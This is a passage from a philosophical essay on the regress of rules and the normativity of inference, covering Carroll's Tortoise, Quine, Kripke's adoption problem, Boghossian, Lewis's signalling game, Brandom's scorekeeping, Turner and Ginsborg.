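The Tortoise agrees, as long as Achilles writes C in his notebook. He now accepts A, B and C, and he still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that Z follows from the three of them. The Tortoise points out that this is another "if" sentence, which somebody might fail to see is true, so Achilles adds it:

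(D) If A, B and C are true, then Z is true.

The Tortoise accepts D as well and asks what happens if he still refuses Z. Achilles answers that "Logic would take you by the throat". The Tortoise replies that anything Logic is good enough to tell him is worth writing down, and has Achilles enter E, the statement that if A, B, C and D are true, then Z is true. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

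Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that nobody responded to this puzzle in Carroll's lifetime. Logicians had, however, replied at once to the puzzle about a barbershop that he published the year before.

Z already followed from A and B, so the argument was valid without C, D and E, though all three are true. Achilles goes wrong when he agrees that the Tortoise must accept C before he has to accept Z, because the Tortoise can repeat the demand however many premises he accepts. The Tortoise always has the premises he needs but doesn't draw the conclusion from them.

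Calling C a rule instead of a premise doesn't help Achilles. Suppose he writes "From A and B, you may infer Z" on a separate page headed "Rules". The Tortoise can accept this sentence too, and then ask whether it allows him to infer Z from the entries in front of him. He has accepted a statement of the rule, but he still has to act on it. Similarly, a formal system with axioms but no rules of inference proves nothing beyond its axioms. The natural deduction systems that logicians devised in the 1930s have rules and no axioms, and people can prove a great deal in them, but someone still has to apply the rules.

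The Tortoise seems never to really accept C. If someone agrees that Z is true if A and B are, agrees to A and B, and then won't agree to Z, we would probably doubt that they understood the word "if". This supports Carroll's moral, although it might be raised as an objection. If accepting an "if" sentence partly consists in being ready to infer with it, nobody can acquire that readiness by first accepting the sentence. The British philosopher Peter Winch drew a similar lesson in a passage quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*. He wrote that being taught about logical relations between propositions is not enough, because learning to infer is "learning to do something".

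The regress is also a problem for the hidden-premise account of the rain example. A speaker who adds "if it is raining, the streets will be wet" still has to infer the conclusion from her two premises, and adding a third premise to justify that step would start the regress. So everyone has to allow that some inferences need no further premise. The step from rain to wet streets need not be one of them, because a defender of the hidden premise can use Peirce's test and stop adding premises at logical principles, which add no fact to the argument. Carroll's story is therefore neutral between formal and material inference.

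### Quine on truth by convention

In the 1930s Rudolf Carnap and other empiricists held that logic is true by convention. On their view, people decide how to use words like "if", "not" and "all", and the truths of logic follow from those decisions. This would explain why nobody needs experiments to find out whether modus ponens is valid. The American philosopher W. V. Quine raised a difficulty for this view in "Truth by Convention" (1936), where he acknowledged Carroll.

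There are infinitely many logical truths, so people can't make them true one at a time. The conventions have to be general. Suppose a community lays down that every sentence of the form "if P, then P" is true. To show that this makes "if it is snowing, it is snowing" true, someone has to reason as follows:

- Every sentence of the form "if P, then P" is true.
- "If it is snowing, it is snowing" has that form.
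- So "if it is snowing, it is snowing" is true.

Applying a general convention to a particular case is a logical inference. If another convention makes that inference correct, that convention must also be general, and applying it takes another inference. People therefore need logic to derive logic from their conventions.

Quine considered a reply close to pragmatism, that people may adopt conventions through their behaviour and put them into words later, as grammarians write down the grammar of a language people already speak. He conceded that this fits what we do. But he worried that a convention nobody states or deliberately chooses is a convention in name only, and that calling logic conventional in this sense adds little to saying that people firmly accept it.

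In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis tried to show that the concept of convention can still explain behavior. People drive on the left, without needing to have agreed on it, because each expects the others to and prefers to do the same as long as they do. This explains driving on the left well, but it can't explain where the ability to reason comes from, because Lewis's drivers already reason from their expectations about one another. A pragmatist who traces logic to practice needs a kind of practice that people can take part in before they can reason.

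### The adoption problem

Quine later proposed that logic could be revised in the light of experience, like physics. In 1968 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested one such revision, giving up the distributive law to make sense of quantum mechanics. This law lets us infer "either A and B, or A and C" from "A, and either B or C". In lectures he gave in 1974, Kripke attacked the idea of adopting a logic as one adopts a scientific theory. One of these lectures was published as Kripke (2024), *The Question of Logic*.

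Kripke imagines a man who doesn't infer from "all ravens are black" that this raven is black. Logicians call this inference universal instantiation. In a passage quoted in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic* (Boghossian and Wright, 2024), Kripke says that it won't help to tell the man that every universal statement implies each of its instances. To use this premise, he would have to reason that "all ravens are black" is a universal statement and therefore implies its instances. But that reasoning also goes from "every" to an instance, which is the kind of inference he doesn't make.

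Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, named this the adoption problem and developed it. In *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, Birman (2023) defines adopting a principle as accepting it and then, because of this, starting to infer in accordance with it. *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic* describes adoption of universal instantiation as "either unnecessary or impossible". People who already infer this way have nothing to adopt, and others can't use the principle even after accepting it.

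Adoption in this sense is only one way to acquire a habit of inference. As Boghossian and Wright point out, a community might slip into a habit without considering a statement of it. Someone might even read the statement and start to infer correctly because of some extremely unlikely quirk of the brain. This wouldn't be adoption, because the statement's content would not have guided the reader.

### Which rules the argument covers

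The argument works best for universal instantiation and modus ponens, because almost any rule is both general and conditional. Boghossian and Wright illustrate this with castling in chess. The rule says that the player may castle if neither the king nor the rook has moved, the squares between them are empty, and the king is not in check and does not cross or land on an attacked square. On what they call the inferential model, a player uses universal instantiation to apply the general rule to her own position, sees that the position meets the conditions, and uses modus ponens to infer that she may castle. Someone who lacked either ability could not use a statement of the rule for castling, or a statement of the missing rule of inference.

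Someone who already has both abilities may be able to adopt other rules, such as the rules for negation. Conjunction introduction, which lets us infer "P and Q" from the separate claims P and Q, is a harder case. The rule has two conditions, and a person who never puts two claims together might be unable to see that he meets both. But we can restate it as "if you accept P, then if you accept Q, you may infer 'P and Q'". A person who accepts P can use modus ponens to reach "if you accept Q, you may infer 'P and Q'". If he also accepts Q, he can use modus ponens again to conclude that he may infer "P and Q". He never has to combine the two conditions, so it seems he could adopt the rule.

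The speaker in a talk announced by the Saul Kripke Center claimed that the argument covers only rather artificial restrictions of some classical rules, and no classical rule in full generality. Universal instantiation shows how this might work. A woman might apply general statements about inferences to particular inferences but never apply general statements about birds to particular birds. If someone tells her that every universal statement implies its instances, she can apply this to "all ravens are black" and so extend her reasoning to ravens. She can adopt the unrestricted rule because she already uses a restricted version of it.

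Boghossian and Wright also question two assumptions in the argument. Even if applying universal instantiation requires an instance of it, it doesn't follow that the person must have reasoned this way before hearing the rule. Perhaps hearing the rule leads him to start making the inference about ravens and the inference that applies the rule to ravens at the same time. This suggestion seems to help only if a statement can guide someone without an inference, because otherwise he has to apply the rule to itself before applying it to anything else.

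Some think that a general statement may well be able to guide a person who doesn't infer anything from it. A tennis player who decides to come to the net after her first serve and stay back after her second can act on this decision throughout a match without stopping to infer what it requires. The example is convincing about tennis, but it doesn't show that a general statement could guide someone who was unable to draw the inference, because the player could draw it if her coach asked her to.

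Boghossian and Wright then offer a different adoption problem, which needs neither assumption. They borrow Padró's character Harry, who has some understanding of "all" but never applies universal instantiation. Harry can look at a tray and report that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers, but when he is told something about all the biscuits, he doesn't infer anything about a particular one. Any statement of universal instantiation will contain "all", "every" or some equivalent, and Harry will understand that word in his usual way, which gives him no reason to infer anything about instances. If the statement changes how he reasons, it must have changed what he understands by "all" in some way other than by instructing him. Alternatively, his old understanding may already have committed him to the rule, in which case he has discovered a commitment rather than adopted anything new.

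We could avoid the word "all" by telling Harry that if there is no raven that isn't black, then this raven is black, but he would then need to understand "no" and "there is", and the same problem can arise for those words. Boghossian and Wright think the problem could affect all the standard logical words, depending on which of them a language defines in terms of others. It is less clear that the problem affects conjunction introduction, because the restated rule mentions the word "and" without using it.

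One can accept all this and still think that people can revise their logic. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021), in *How to adopt a logic*, argue that the adoption problem doesn't affect any significant revision. For example, intuitionists reject the general inference from "not not P" to P. A mathematician who becomes an intuitionist can tell herself never to make that inference, recognise a case of it, and hold back. She needs universal instantiation and modus ponens to do this, but intuitionists accept both. In his reply to Kripke, Timothy Williamson recalls contemporaries at Oxford who took up intuitionistic logic. Putnam likewise wanted people to stop using a rule, and it is easier to teach someone to do that by instruction than to teach them to start using universal instantiation. Even if these replies save much of Quine's view, they don't show how someone who couldn't infer at all could learn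 to do so from a statement of the rules.

### Boghossian on following epistemic rules

A related regress threatens the popular view that people form beliefs rationally by following general rules such as modus ponens. Boghossian (2008), in *Epistemic Rules*, finds this view very natural. Someone who knows almost nothing about mitochondria can still be certain that all mitochondria are mitochondria, presumably because they accept every sentence of the form "All Fs are Fs". People also reason well about endless new subjects after learning from finitely many examples, which suggests that they have learned something general.

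Boghossian gives the example of a policy of answering every email immediately. To follow this policy, and not merely conform to it, he must answer emails because he has accepted the policy. So when an email arrives, he must recognise it as one and infer that he should answer it. If inferring is also rule-following, he must follow the rule "from 'if C, do A' and C, conclude 'do A'". Following that rule requires another inference, and so on.

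The following five claims therefore can't all be true:

- People can follow rules.
- Following a rule means acting on one's acceptance of it.
- Accepting a rule means being in a mental state, such as an intention, with the general rule as its content.
- Acting on such a state in a particular case takes an inference.
- Inferring is a way of following a rule.

This problem differs from Kripke's puzzle about "plus" and "quus". Even if it is a fact that Jones intends to add, she still has to get from this general intention to the answer 125. The problem also differs from Carroll's regress as Boghossian reads it, which concerns how we can justify our rules of inference. Boghossian's own regress would prevent people from following bad rules as well as good ones.

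Boghossian considers several ways out. People do seem able to follow rules, and he thinks that denying that inferring is a way of following a rule would mean giving up deduction, since a person who deduces something has a general reason for doing so. Another proposal is that accepting modus ponens is just a disposition to infer in accordance with it. This looks more promising, because nobody has to make an inference to exercise a disposition, but it brings back the finitude and error problems. Boghossian adds that a person's acceptance of modus ponens explains why she is disposed to draw its conclusions, so it can't be that disposition, because nothing can explain itself. (A dispositionalist could reply that her upbringing or the structure of her brain explains the disposition.) Moving the rule into an unconscious part of the brain doesn't help either. If the brain represents the rule, it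 needs an inference to apply the rule, and if it doesn't represent the rule, it only has a disposition.

The remaining claim is that acting on a general rule requires an inference. Boghossian suggests that we might have to accept as a basic fact that a general rule can be someone's reason for a belief without any inference in between. In 2008 he wasn't sure that this made sense, but in a later paper he and Wright tried to make it plausible with the example of a tennis player.

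A pragmatist might deny that the simplest inferences are cases of following a rule. Boghossian describes a roulette player, Nora, who bets all her money on 36 because of a hunch. She isn't following any rule, but we can still call her belief that 36 will come up irrational. In the same way, adults can judge a child's inferences correct or incorrect before the child has accepted any rule about them. Boghossian could reply that the adults' judgments don't show that the child draws her conclusions for a reason. This is a good reply, and a pragmatist has to explain how being corrected by others could turn a reaction into a reasoned step.

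### An inborn ability or a shared practice

All these arguments support the view that the ability to infer is explanatorily prior to rules of inference. At least for the most basic rules, people must be able to infer before they can use a statement of the rule. But the arguments don't show that this ability is social. If the Tortoise had concluded Z from A and B, the regress would never have started, whether he had learned to do this from others or was born able to do it. Boghossian and Wright leave both possibilities open when they say that the practice of universal instantiation may be hard-wired or picked up by immersion. An inborn ability is a serious possibility, since some infants seem to reason by elimination before they can speak.

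Immersion may also depend on inborn dispositions. Suppose Harry's aunt tells him that all the eggs in a box are cracked, and corrects him when he picks one out and expects it to be whole. If he has to learn a rule from this, that whatever someone says of "all" he should expect of each one, he needs universal instantiation again to apply the rule to the next box. Her corrections can teach him only if they change his habits without requiring him to reason from them, as practice improves a tennis serve. For that, he must already be disposed to respond to correction in the right way.

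A similar thought appears in *Action and Necessity* (Wee 2024), which reads Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* as holding that logic is founded on action and that natural human reactions make language possible. On this reading, people can share a practice partly because they already react alike. A pragmatist can reply that an inborn reaction is not yet an inference, just as the parrot that squawks the right word in the cold hasn't made a claim. But this reply relies on Brandom's view of inference, which neither Carroll's regress nor the adoption problem supports.

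The regresses also do not establish constitutive priority, since Frege could accept them all and still insist that Z follows from A and B whether or not anyone infers it. The ability to infer also includes the ability to infer badly. Someone who believes that the streets will be wet if it rains, and concludes from wet streets that it has rained, commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, and he can do so without first accepting a rule that permits it. An inborn disposition to reason this way would stop a regress as effectively as a disposition to use modus ponens.

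## How a practice makes some moves correct

When a pupil who is adding 2 writes 1004 after 1000, his teacher tells him he is wrong. Each continues the series in the way that comes naturally, so neither is interpreting anything. If practice makes 1002 the right answer, a pragmatist has to explain how the teacher's correction can show more than a difference in their habits.

The pragmatist has to explain what people ought to do in terms of what they actually do, without presupposing a stated rule. Saying that 1002 follows from a stated rule doesn't help, because someone has to apply the statement, and the regress starts again. Nor is it enough that most people write 1002, because sometimes nearly everyone makes the same mistake. The "ought" can be modest. Someone may have an excellent reason to use a word incorrectly, so the pragmatist only has to explain what makes the use incorrect.

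### Kripke's sceptical solution

Kripke's sceptic concluded that no fact about Jones makes it true that she means plus. A straight solution would find a fact that the sceptic missed. Kripke thought Wittgenstein offered a sceptical solution, which accepts that there is no such fact and argues that people can talk about meaning without one.

Philosophers usually explain the sentence "Jones means plus" by saying what would make it true. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Kripke's Wittgenstein instead asks when people may properly assert it, and what they gain from a practice of asserting it under those conditions.

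Suppose Jones applies for a job in a grocer's shop, and the grocer gives her some sums. She gets nearly all of them right, and when she once forgets to carry, he can see what she was trying to do. He may now say that she means addition by "plus". If she answered 5 to 68 + 57 and stuck to it, he would no longer say this, and he would not let her work the till. According to Kripke, for others to say that Jones means addition, her answers must agree with the community's in enough cases, especially the simple ones, and her wrong answers must not be too bizarre. The practice of saying what someone means by "plus" is useful because people need to know whom they can trust with sums.

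We say that if Jones means plus by "+", she will answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. Kripke takes this to mean that we no longer say she means plus if she keeps giving answers like 5, not that a state of meaning plus will produce the answer.

Jones's confidence in her answer does not make it correct. If she had always lived alone, her only basis for saying that she ought to answer 125 would be her inclination to do so, and any answer that seemed right to her would count as right. Other people provide a check because their inclinations can differ from hers. Kripke therefore thought that the idea of a rule guiding someone has no content if we consider that person in isolation.

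In *A Sceptical Guide to Meaning and Rules* (2006), Kusch divides this case for a communal account into three steps. The first is to reject the view that what a speaker means determines in advance which uses are correct. The second is to replace conditions for truth with conditions for assertion, and the third is to argue that the conditions we actually use rule out a private rule-follower. Boghossian rejects the third step because he thinks one can state conditions for assertion without mentioning anyone else. For example, Jones might call an answer wrong when she checks it and gets a different one.

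### When everybody is wrong

Simon Blackburn objected that if whatever seems right to a solitary person counts as right, then whatever seems right to everyone in a community should count as right for the community. But whole communities make mistakes, even in arithmetic. In 1873 William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places. He had gone wrong at the 528th, and nobody noticed for about seventy years.

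Kripke anticipated this objection. He denied that the correct answer is by definition the one nearly everyone would give, which would just be the dispositional theory applied to a community. His conditions cover when people may call an answer correct, and leave open what makes it correct. Someone who repeats Shanks's calculation and finds the error may say that he went wrong, and others who check will agree. The practice therefore allows people to discover that everyone was mistaken.

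This is a reasonable account of the errors that people find, but Shanks's digit would still have been wrong if nobody had ever checked it. Kripke can explain why we say this, but not what makes it true. Wright was willing to accept a similar limit. He thought uses of language might still be correct or incorrect in a "thinner" sense than objective meaning would allow.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more serious objection, that the sceptical solution is incoherent. According to the solution, there are no facts about meaning, but the grocer may say "Jones means plus" in some conditions and not in others. The sceptic can ask what makes these the conditions for using that sentence. Perhaps the sentence follows Kripke's condition until next Tuesday and a different one afterwards. If no fact rules this out, nothing settles whether the grocer has used the sentence properly.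 If some fact does, there are facts of the kind the solution denied.

George Wilson replies that Kripke's Wittgenstein rejects only one conception of facts about meaning, on which a speaker first singles out a property and then ties her word to it. Ordinary facts about what people mean can remain. Alexander Miller thinks that Wilson's version is open to the sceptic's challenge too. Wilson's version is easier to believe than a flat denial that there are facts about meaning, but he has to say what the ordinary facts consist in, as anyone offering a straight solution would.

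### Custom, training and a life alone

Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker thought that Kripke should never have taken his sceptic seriously. Kripke's sceptic says that nobody means anything by their words, whereas an ordinary sceptic might say only that we can't know what we mean. Baker and Hacker called the first view "conceptual nihilism" and considered it self-refuting. On their reading of Wittgenstein, understanding a rule is mastery of a technique, which people show by what they do. A technique requires regular action over time, but not more than one person. Colin McGinn agreed that Wittgenstein required a rule to be followed on many occasions, but not by many people.

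McDowell also rejects the sceptical solution, but he thinks that following a rule depends on a communal custom. A walker who turns right at a signpost is acting as she has been trained to. One could train a pigeon to do the same, but the walker's training also initiated her into a custom of going by signposts. Without such a custom, the post would be just a pointed piece of wood and would give her nothing to go by.

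On this view, the custom makes the post a sign that points right, so a walker who turns left has misread it, even if a whole coach party does the same. McDowell can therefore allow for shared mistakes more easily than someone who makes the community's verdict decisive. But he explains the correct turn by appealing to custom and initiation, which already involve getting things right and wrong. In Miller's development of the view, these notions have no further philosophical explanation.

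Philosophers test these views by imagining someone who has always been alone. Robinson Crusoe is a poor example, because he spoke English before he was shipwrecked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* describes the "community view" as the claim that language must be actually social, not just potentially social. Suppose the islander who keeps a tally of the days groups her strokes in fives, one for each finger. One morning she notices a group of six, rubs out the extra stroke and adds it to the next group. She seems to have corrected a mistake, but someone could say she has only changed her mind.

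Christopher Peacocke argued that we need public criteria to distinguish what seems right to a person from what is right, and that only membership of a community provides them. On his view, the islander has one impression from yesterday and another from this morning, and no way to decide between them. Blackburn replied that a solitary person can interact with her past self, and with the signs she used then, much as people interact with one another. The islander can compare her fingers with the marks. If this comparison only sets one impression against another, the same is true when a community revises an earlier verdict.

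Wittgenstein's remark that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right" is about someone who keeps a diary of a sensation that only that person could know about. The islander's marks are on a wall, so even if nobody ever visits, a visitor could learn her system and point out a group of six.

Kripke allowed us to say that a solitary person such as Crusoe follows rules, as long as we recognize that we are then taking him into our community and applying our criteria to him. This view is milder than readers often suppose. An individualist can accept most of it and still deny that following rules is social. We also apply our own criteria when we decide whether an uninhabited island has a volcano, but the volcano's existence doesn't depend on our community.

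Claudine Verheggen defends a different social requirement. She thinks a person must have used some words to communicate with somebody, but needn't have meant by them what other people mean. Drawing on Donald Davidson, she argues that nobody can have standards without being aware that she might be mistaken, and that this awareness can come only from talking with another person about a world they share. The islander looks like a counterexample, since she noticed the extra stroke without help. Verheggen could reply that the islander was only tidying the wall and didn't see the stroke as a mistake.

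The individualists seem to be right that the islander could follow a rule, but the example is convincing because she goes back and changes the group of six. If she never reacted to such a group, we would have little reason to say she was following a rule rather than merely conforming to one. Correction therefore seems to matter more than how many people are involved, although in ordinary life other people do much of the correcting.

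Other people matter more directly when someone adopts their words. In an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, a man tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, even if he has always used the word this way, because arthritis affects only joints. Paul Horwich explains such cases by saying that a person means by a word whatever it means in their linguistic community. This explanation fits "arthritis", but it doesn't apply to marks that only the islander uses.

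### Lewis's signalling game

David Lewis used the same theory of convention to explain why people drive on the left and how they come to share a system of signals. His example of signaling was the story of Paul Revere, who waited outside Boston in 1775 for news of the British troops. The sexton of the Old North Church was to signal their route by hanging lanterns in the steeple.

A simple version of the game has two states, two signals and two acts. The troops come by land or by sea, the sexton hangs one lantern or two, and Revere warns people of an attack by land or by sea. Both men want the warning to match the route, and neither cares which signal stands for which route.

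The sexton's strategy fixes how many lanterns he hangs for each route, and he has four to choose from. Revere's strategy fixes which warning he gives for each signal, and he also has four, so there are sixteen pairs. If the two routes are equally likely, the chance of a correct warning is as follows:

| Sexton's strategy | Revere: one means land, two means sea | Revere: one means sea, two means land | Revere: always warns of land | Revere: always warns of sea |
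|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Two for land, one for sea | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always one | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always two | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Only two of the sixteen pairs succeed every time. Two others fail every time, because Revere takes each signal to mean the opposite of what the sexton means by it. In the remaining twelve, the sexton sends the same signal whatever he sees or Revere ignores the signal, so Revere is right half the time.

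Suppose the two men have settled on one lantern for land and two for sea. If the sexton alone switched the signals, Revere would always give the wrong warning, and if the sexton alone hung one lantern every night, Revere would be right only half the time. Any change by either man alone would leave both worse off, so each keeps to the arrangement as long as he expects the other to, and nobody has to enforce it. If both switched together, they would do just as well as before, and Lewis calls the arrangement a convention because it has this alternative. He also required that the participants know these things about one another, and know that they know them.

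The men could have agreed on their signals by talking only if they already had a language. Lewis pointed out that precedent can also establish signals, since people tend to repeat what worked last time. The players don't have to reason about each other. Imagine that the sexton keeps an urn for each route and draws a ball marked "one" or "two" to decide how many lanterns to hang, while Revere draws his warning from an urn for each signal. After every success, each man puts his ball back with another like it. In 2009 the philosopher Brian Skyrms and three mathematicians proved that when the two routes are equally likely, players who learn this way settle with probability 1 on one of the two perfect signaling systems. A convention can therefore arise among creatures that can't yet infer anything, which Lewis's example of drivers couldn't show because his drivers reason.

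It is less clear that a convention creates any obligation. If the sexton hangs two lanterns when the troops are coming by land, he departs from the regularity and Revere gives the wrong warning. Lewis thought people would usually say the sexton ought to have conformed, because he himself wanted to and others reasonably expected him to. But this "ought" comes from a general view about how people should act, not from the convention. Horwich explains the "ought" of meaning in a similar way. If people should believe what is true, then Jones ought to believe that 68 + 57 is 125. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected to Lewis that people who share a convention feel entitled to rebuke those who break it, and that interlocking preferences and expectations don't explain this entitlement.

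Lewis could answer that a signal can be wrong without breaking any obligation. A burglar's lookout who whistles once instead of twice has given the wrong signal by the burglars' system, though nobody thinks he had a duty to give the right one. But the burglars have used their system only finitely many times, and their whistles so far also fit a system in which the signals swap meanings next week. Lewis would need to say why the lookout is answerable to the simpler system, and the burglars' preferences don't obviously settle this, because they have never considered the other one. His account of natural properties might help, but his account of convention doesn't settle the matter by itself.

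### Brandom against regulism and regularism

Brandom begins *Making It Explicit* by rejecting two accounts of norms. One is regulism, his name for the view that every norm is an explicitly stated rule. This view leads back to the regress of interpretations, since applying one stated rule correctly would require another rule. Brandom concludes that some norms must be implicit in what people do before anybody states them.

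Brandom uses "regularism" for the view that a norm is nothing more than a regularity in behaviour. He objects that any finite stretch of behaviour fits many regularities, just as the pupil's numbers up to 1000 fitted both his own rule and his teacher's. To call someone's next act wrong, we have to say which pattern the person was supposed to continue, and past behaviour doesn't decide this. Even if the behaviour fitted only one pattern, departing from it would not have to be a mistake. For example, a planet that strays from its predicted orbit has made no mistake, although the astronomers who predicted the orbit may have.

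Brandom proposes that people create norms by treating one another's acts as correct or incorrect. He imagines a community whose members beat anyone who enters a particular hut without showing a leaf from a particular kind of tree. They can treat the act as incorrect without having a word for "incorrect", just as young children object to a wrong move in a game before they can state its rules. A beating hurts whatever the norms are, but the community could also punish an offender by barring him from its weekly festival. This punishment changes what he may do, and it works only if the others treat his attending as another offence.

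In language, the main moves that people treat as correct or incorrect are claims. According to Brandom's *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment, and others can always ask what entitles the speaker to it. To understand the claim, a listener has to know what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle the speaker to it and what is incompatible with it. Two claims are incompatible if being committed to one rules out being entitled to the other.

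### Keeping score on a beach

Kibble's *Discourse as practice* describes how speakers in Brandom's theory keep "scoreboards" of their own and each other's commitments and entitlements.

On a beach with Omar, Ruth looks through her binoculars and says, "There's a porpoise out there." Omar tells his daughter that there is a porpoise in the bay. "What a beautiful fish," says Ruth. "But porpoises are mammals," says Omar. Ruth asks how he knows, and he tells her that they suckle their young. "All right," she says, "it isn't a fish."

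When Ruth says there is a porpoise, Omar counts her as committed to that claim. He thinks it follows that the animal is a mammal, so he counts her as committed to that too, whether or not she would agree. He treats her as entitled to her claim because she has the binoculars. He then repeats the claim to his daughter on Ruth's authority. If his daughter doubted him, he could refer her to Ruth.

Ruth keeps score of Omar too. She heard him repeat her claim, so she counts him as committed to it and entitled to it by her testimony. At this point she thinks that porpoises are fish, so she also counts him as committed to its being a fish, which he would deny. Just after her remark about the beautiful fish, their scores look like this:

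| Claim | Omar's score for Ruth | Ruth's score for Omar |
|---|---|---|
| It is a porpoise | Committed and entitled | Committed, and entitled by her testimony |
| It is a fish | Committed but not entitled | Committed and entitled |
| It is a mammal | Committed, though she hasn't said so | Not committed |

On Omar's score, Ruth has incompatible commitments, because nothing is both a fish and a mammal. He challenges her by saying that porpoises are mammals. Ruth adds this commitment to her score for Omar and asks what entitles him to it. Once she accepts his reason, she removes "it is a fish" from her own commitments and adds "it is a mammal" to both their scores. She could instead have withdrawn her first claim, or denied that porpoises suckle their young, and Omar would then have changed his score differently.

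Brandom holds that speakers often have entitlement by default and keep it until someone challenges them. This is his answer to another apparent regress. Ruth can earn an entitlement by inferring her claim from another one or by relying on someone's testimony, but then she or the other person must already be entitled to something. On his view, social practice settles which claims need a defence from the start. Nobody asks Ruth to prove that her binoculars work, but if she had reported a plesiosaur, Omar would have asked for more evidence.

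People keep score of plans as well as claims. In Kibble's example, a man reasons that he is a bank employee going to work, so he will wear a tie. Others can treat his job as a good reason to wear a tie and count him as committed to doing so. If he turns up without one, they may ask him why.

Suppose a lifeguard arrives with a telescope and says that the animal is a basking shark. Ruth and Omar had agreed that it was a porpoise, so on the lifeguard's score both were wrong. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom complains that philosophers who appeal to the community's verdict treat a community as if it could assess things, when only the people in it can. In his own account, no one keeps an official score, and no verdict, even a unanimous one, makes a claim true. From her own point of view, each speaker distinguishes what other people take to be so from what is so, and she can later make the same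 distinction about her own past claims.

This explains why people treat "everyone believes it" and "it is so" as different claims, which a simple appeal to agreement does not. It doesn't yet explain what makes the lifeguard right. The shark must be part of the explanation, and Pereplyotchik (2021), in *Generative Linguistics Meets Normative Inferentialism*, points out that Brandom's account requires reliable causal connections between perceptible things and the people who perceive them. So Brandom doesn't have to say that correctness depends only on what people say to one another. But the lifeguard's entitlement still depends on people treating her as a reliable observer, and they could be wrong about that too.

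### Whether the assessments are themselves correct

People can assess acts incorrectly. The crowd at the hut might beat a visitor who did show a leaf, because nobody noticed it in his hand. The beating doesn't make his entering wrong, so it seems only correct assessments can make an act incorrect. Brandom then has to say what makes an assessment correct. If he appeals to a further assessment, he faces a regress. If he appeals to how people are disposed to assess, the problem with regularism returns, because their beatings and rebukes also fit many patterns. In 2003 Anandi Hattiangadi argued that Brandom's theory fails for this reason, and by the standards he had used against other theories.

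Brandom accepts that one can always ask whether an assessment is correct. He describes his view as norms all the way down, and he never set out to explain norms in non-normative terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wants to explain meaning by describing how people use words, and he allows himself to describe that use in terms of commitment and entitlement, but not meaning. His project is therefore less ambitious than many readers expect, but it can still be informative.

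The regress in Brandom's account also seems less harmful than the one in regulism. If every application of a rule required another rule, nobody could begin. Omar, however, doesn't need anybody's approval before he corrects Ruth. She can challenge his correction afterwards, and he can defend it. If she lets it pass, the conversation goes on. The regress therefore doesn't stop people from assessing one another, but it leaves open who is right when they disagree. Settling that requires a standard beyond the assessments people have made so far.

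Pereplyotchik answers a different charge, that the account is circular. Brandom says norms depend on "practical attitudes", and some critics take this to mean beliefs that an act is correct or incorrect. Beliefs already have content, which is what Brandom wants to explain. Pereplyotchik thinks the term was badly chosen, and that Brandom meant stances people act out towards one another without yet having any thoughts about correctness. This removes the circle, but it makes it harder to say why the crowd at the hut is treating anything as incorrect rather than just driving people away, as wasps do with intruders at their nest. Brandom's best answer is probably that a visitor to the hut can hold the crowd to account in turn, for example by showing them the leaf they missed.

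Daniel Whiting raises a further difficulty for Brandom's account, in which speech is at bottom a matter of making noises that people permit or forbid. Every correction that arithmetic teachers have ever made fits skaddition as well as addition. Brandom assumes the very standard that Kripke's sceptic was asking about if he replies that it would be correct to permit only the true sum, even for numbers too long for anyone to add. Scorekeeping explains what it is for people to hold one another to a standard better than it explains which standard that is.

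### Turner's doubt that practices are shared

Many accounts of practice assume that participants share something that underlies what they say and do. The social theorist Stephen Turner doubts this. In *Tacitness in Practice Theory*, he describes the usual argument for it, which is that people must share a framework because they communicate and could not do so without one.

Turner asks how different people could acquire the same framework. People can't see one another's unspoken assumptions, so they would have to acquire them from what others say and do, through training that everyone knows is imperfect. To produce exact copies, this process would have to be "little short of magical". Training can make people perform alike, but similar performances don't show that the same assumptions lie behind them. For example, the same prayer, said in the same words, may affect two people quite differently.

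Turner proposes instead that each person acquires their own habits, which are similar enough for people to get by. Some of the similarity comes from the things people handle. For example, American Indians became skilled riders, and he suggests that they may have owed little or nothing to European traditions of horsemanship. Two groups could come to ride in similar ways without sharing a tradition, because both had to stay on the same kind of animal.

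Joseph Rouse and Theodore Schatzki reply that Turner misunderstands practices by treating them as hidden causes of what people do. Rouse thinks a practice is normative from the start, because it divides actions into correct and incorrect, and nothing further grounds that division. Schatzki thinks people's activities can be connected in a practice without those people having everything in common.

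Turner's argument is a problem for McDowell if initiation into a custom means that every learner receives the same thing. It is less of a problem for Brandom. Ruth and Omar had different habits of inference about porpoises, but they could still have a conversation and correct each other. They shared a practice as two people share a dance, without having to take the same steps. But if people can share a practice this way, sharing it does not explain why they agree. Their agreement has to come from how each of them learned, their similar natures and surroundings, and the corrections they give one another.

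### Ginsborg's alternative

Hannah Ginsborg thinks the most basic kind of correctness doesn't depend on other people's assessments. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011), she imagines a child who has learned to count by twos by listening to others recite "2, 4, 6, 8". The child gets to 40 and says "42", and someone asks whether she should have said "43". She can't explain her answer, and she may not know that each number is two more than the last. But the question surprises her, and she insists that 42 comes next.

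According to Ginsborg, the child takes 42 to be appropriate to what she said before, without taking it to accord with any rule. Ginsborg calls this primitive normativity, and she finds it outside arithmetic too. A child sorting objects by colour may feel that a green spoon belongs in the box with the other green things before she has mastered the word "green".

One can also train a parrot to say "green" when it sees something green. Its training explains why it makes that sound, and its nature explains why it goes on to say "green" when it sees new green things rather than, say, only inedible ones. Ginsborg explains the child's behaviour in the same two ways. The child says "42" because of her natural tendencies, not because of her sense that the answer is appropriate. But unlike the parrot, she does take her answer to fit.

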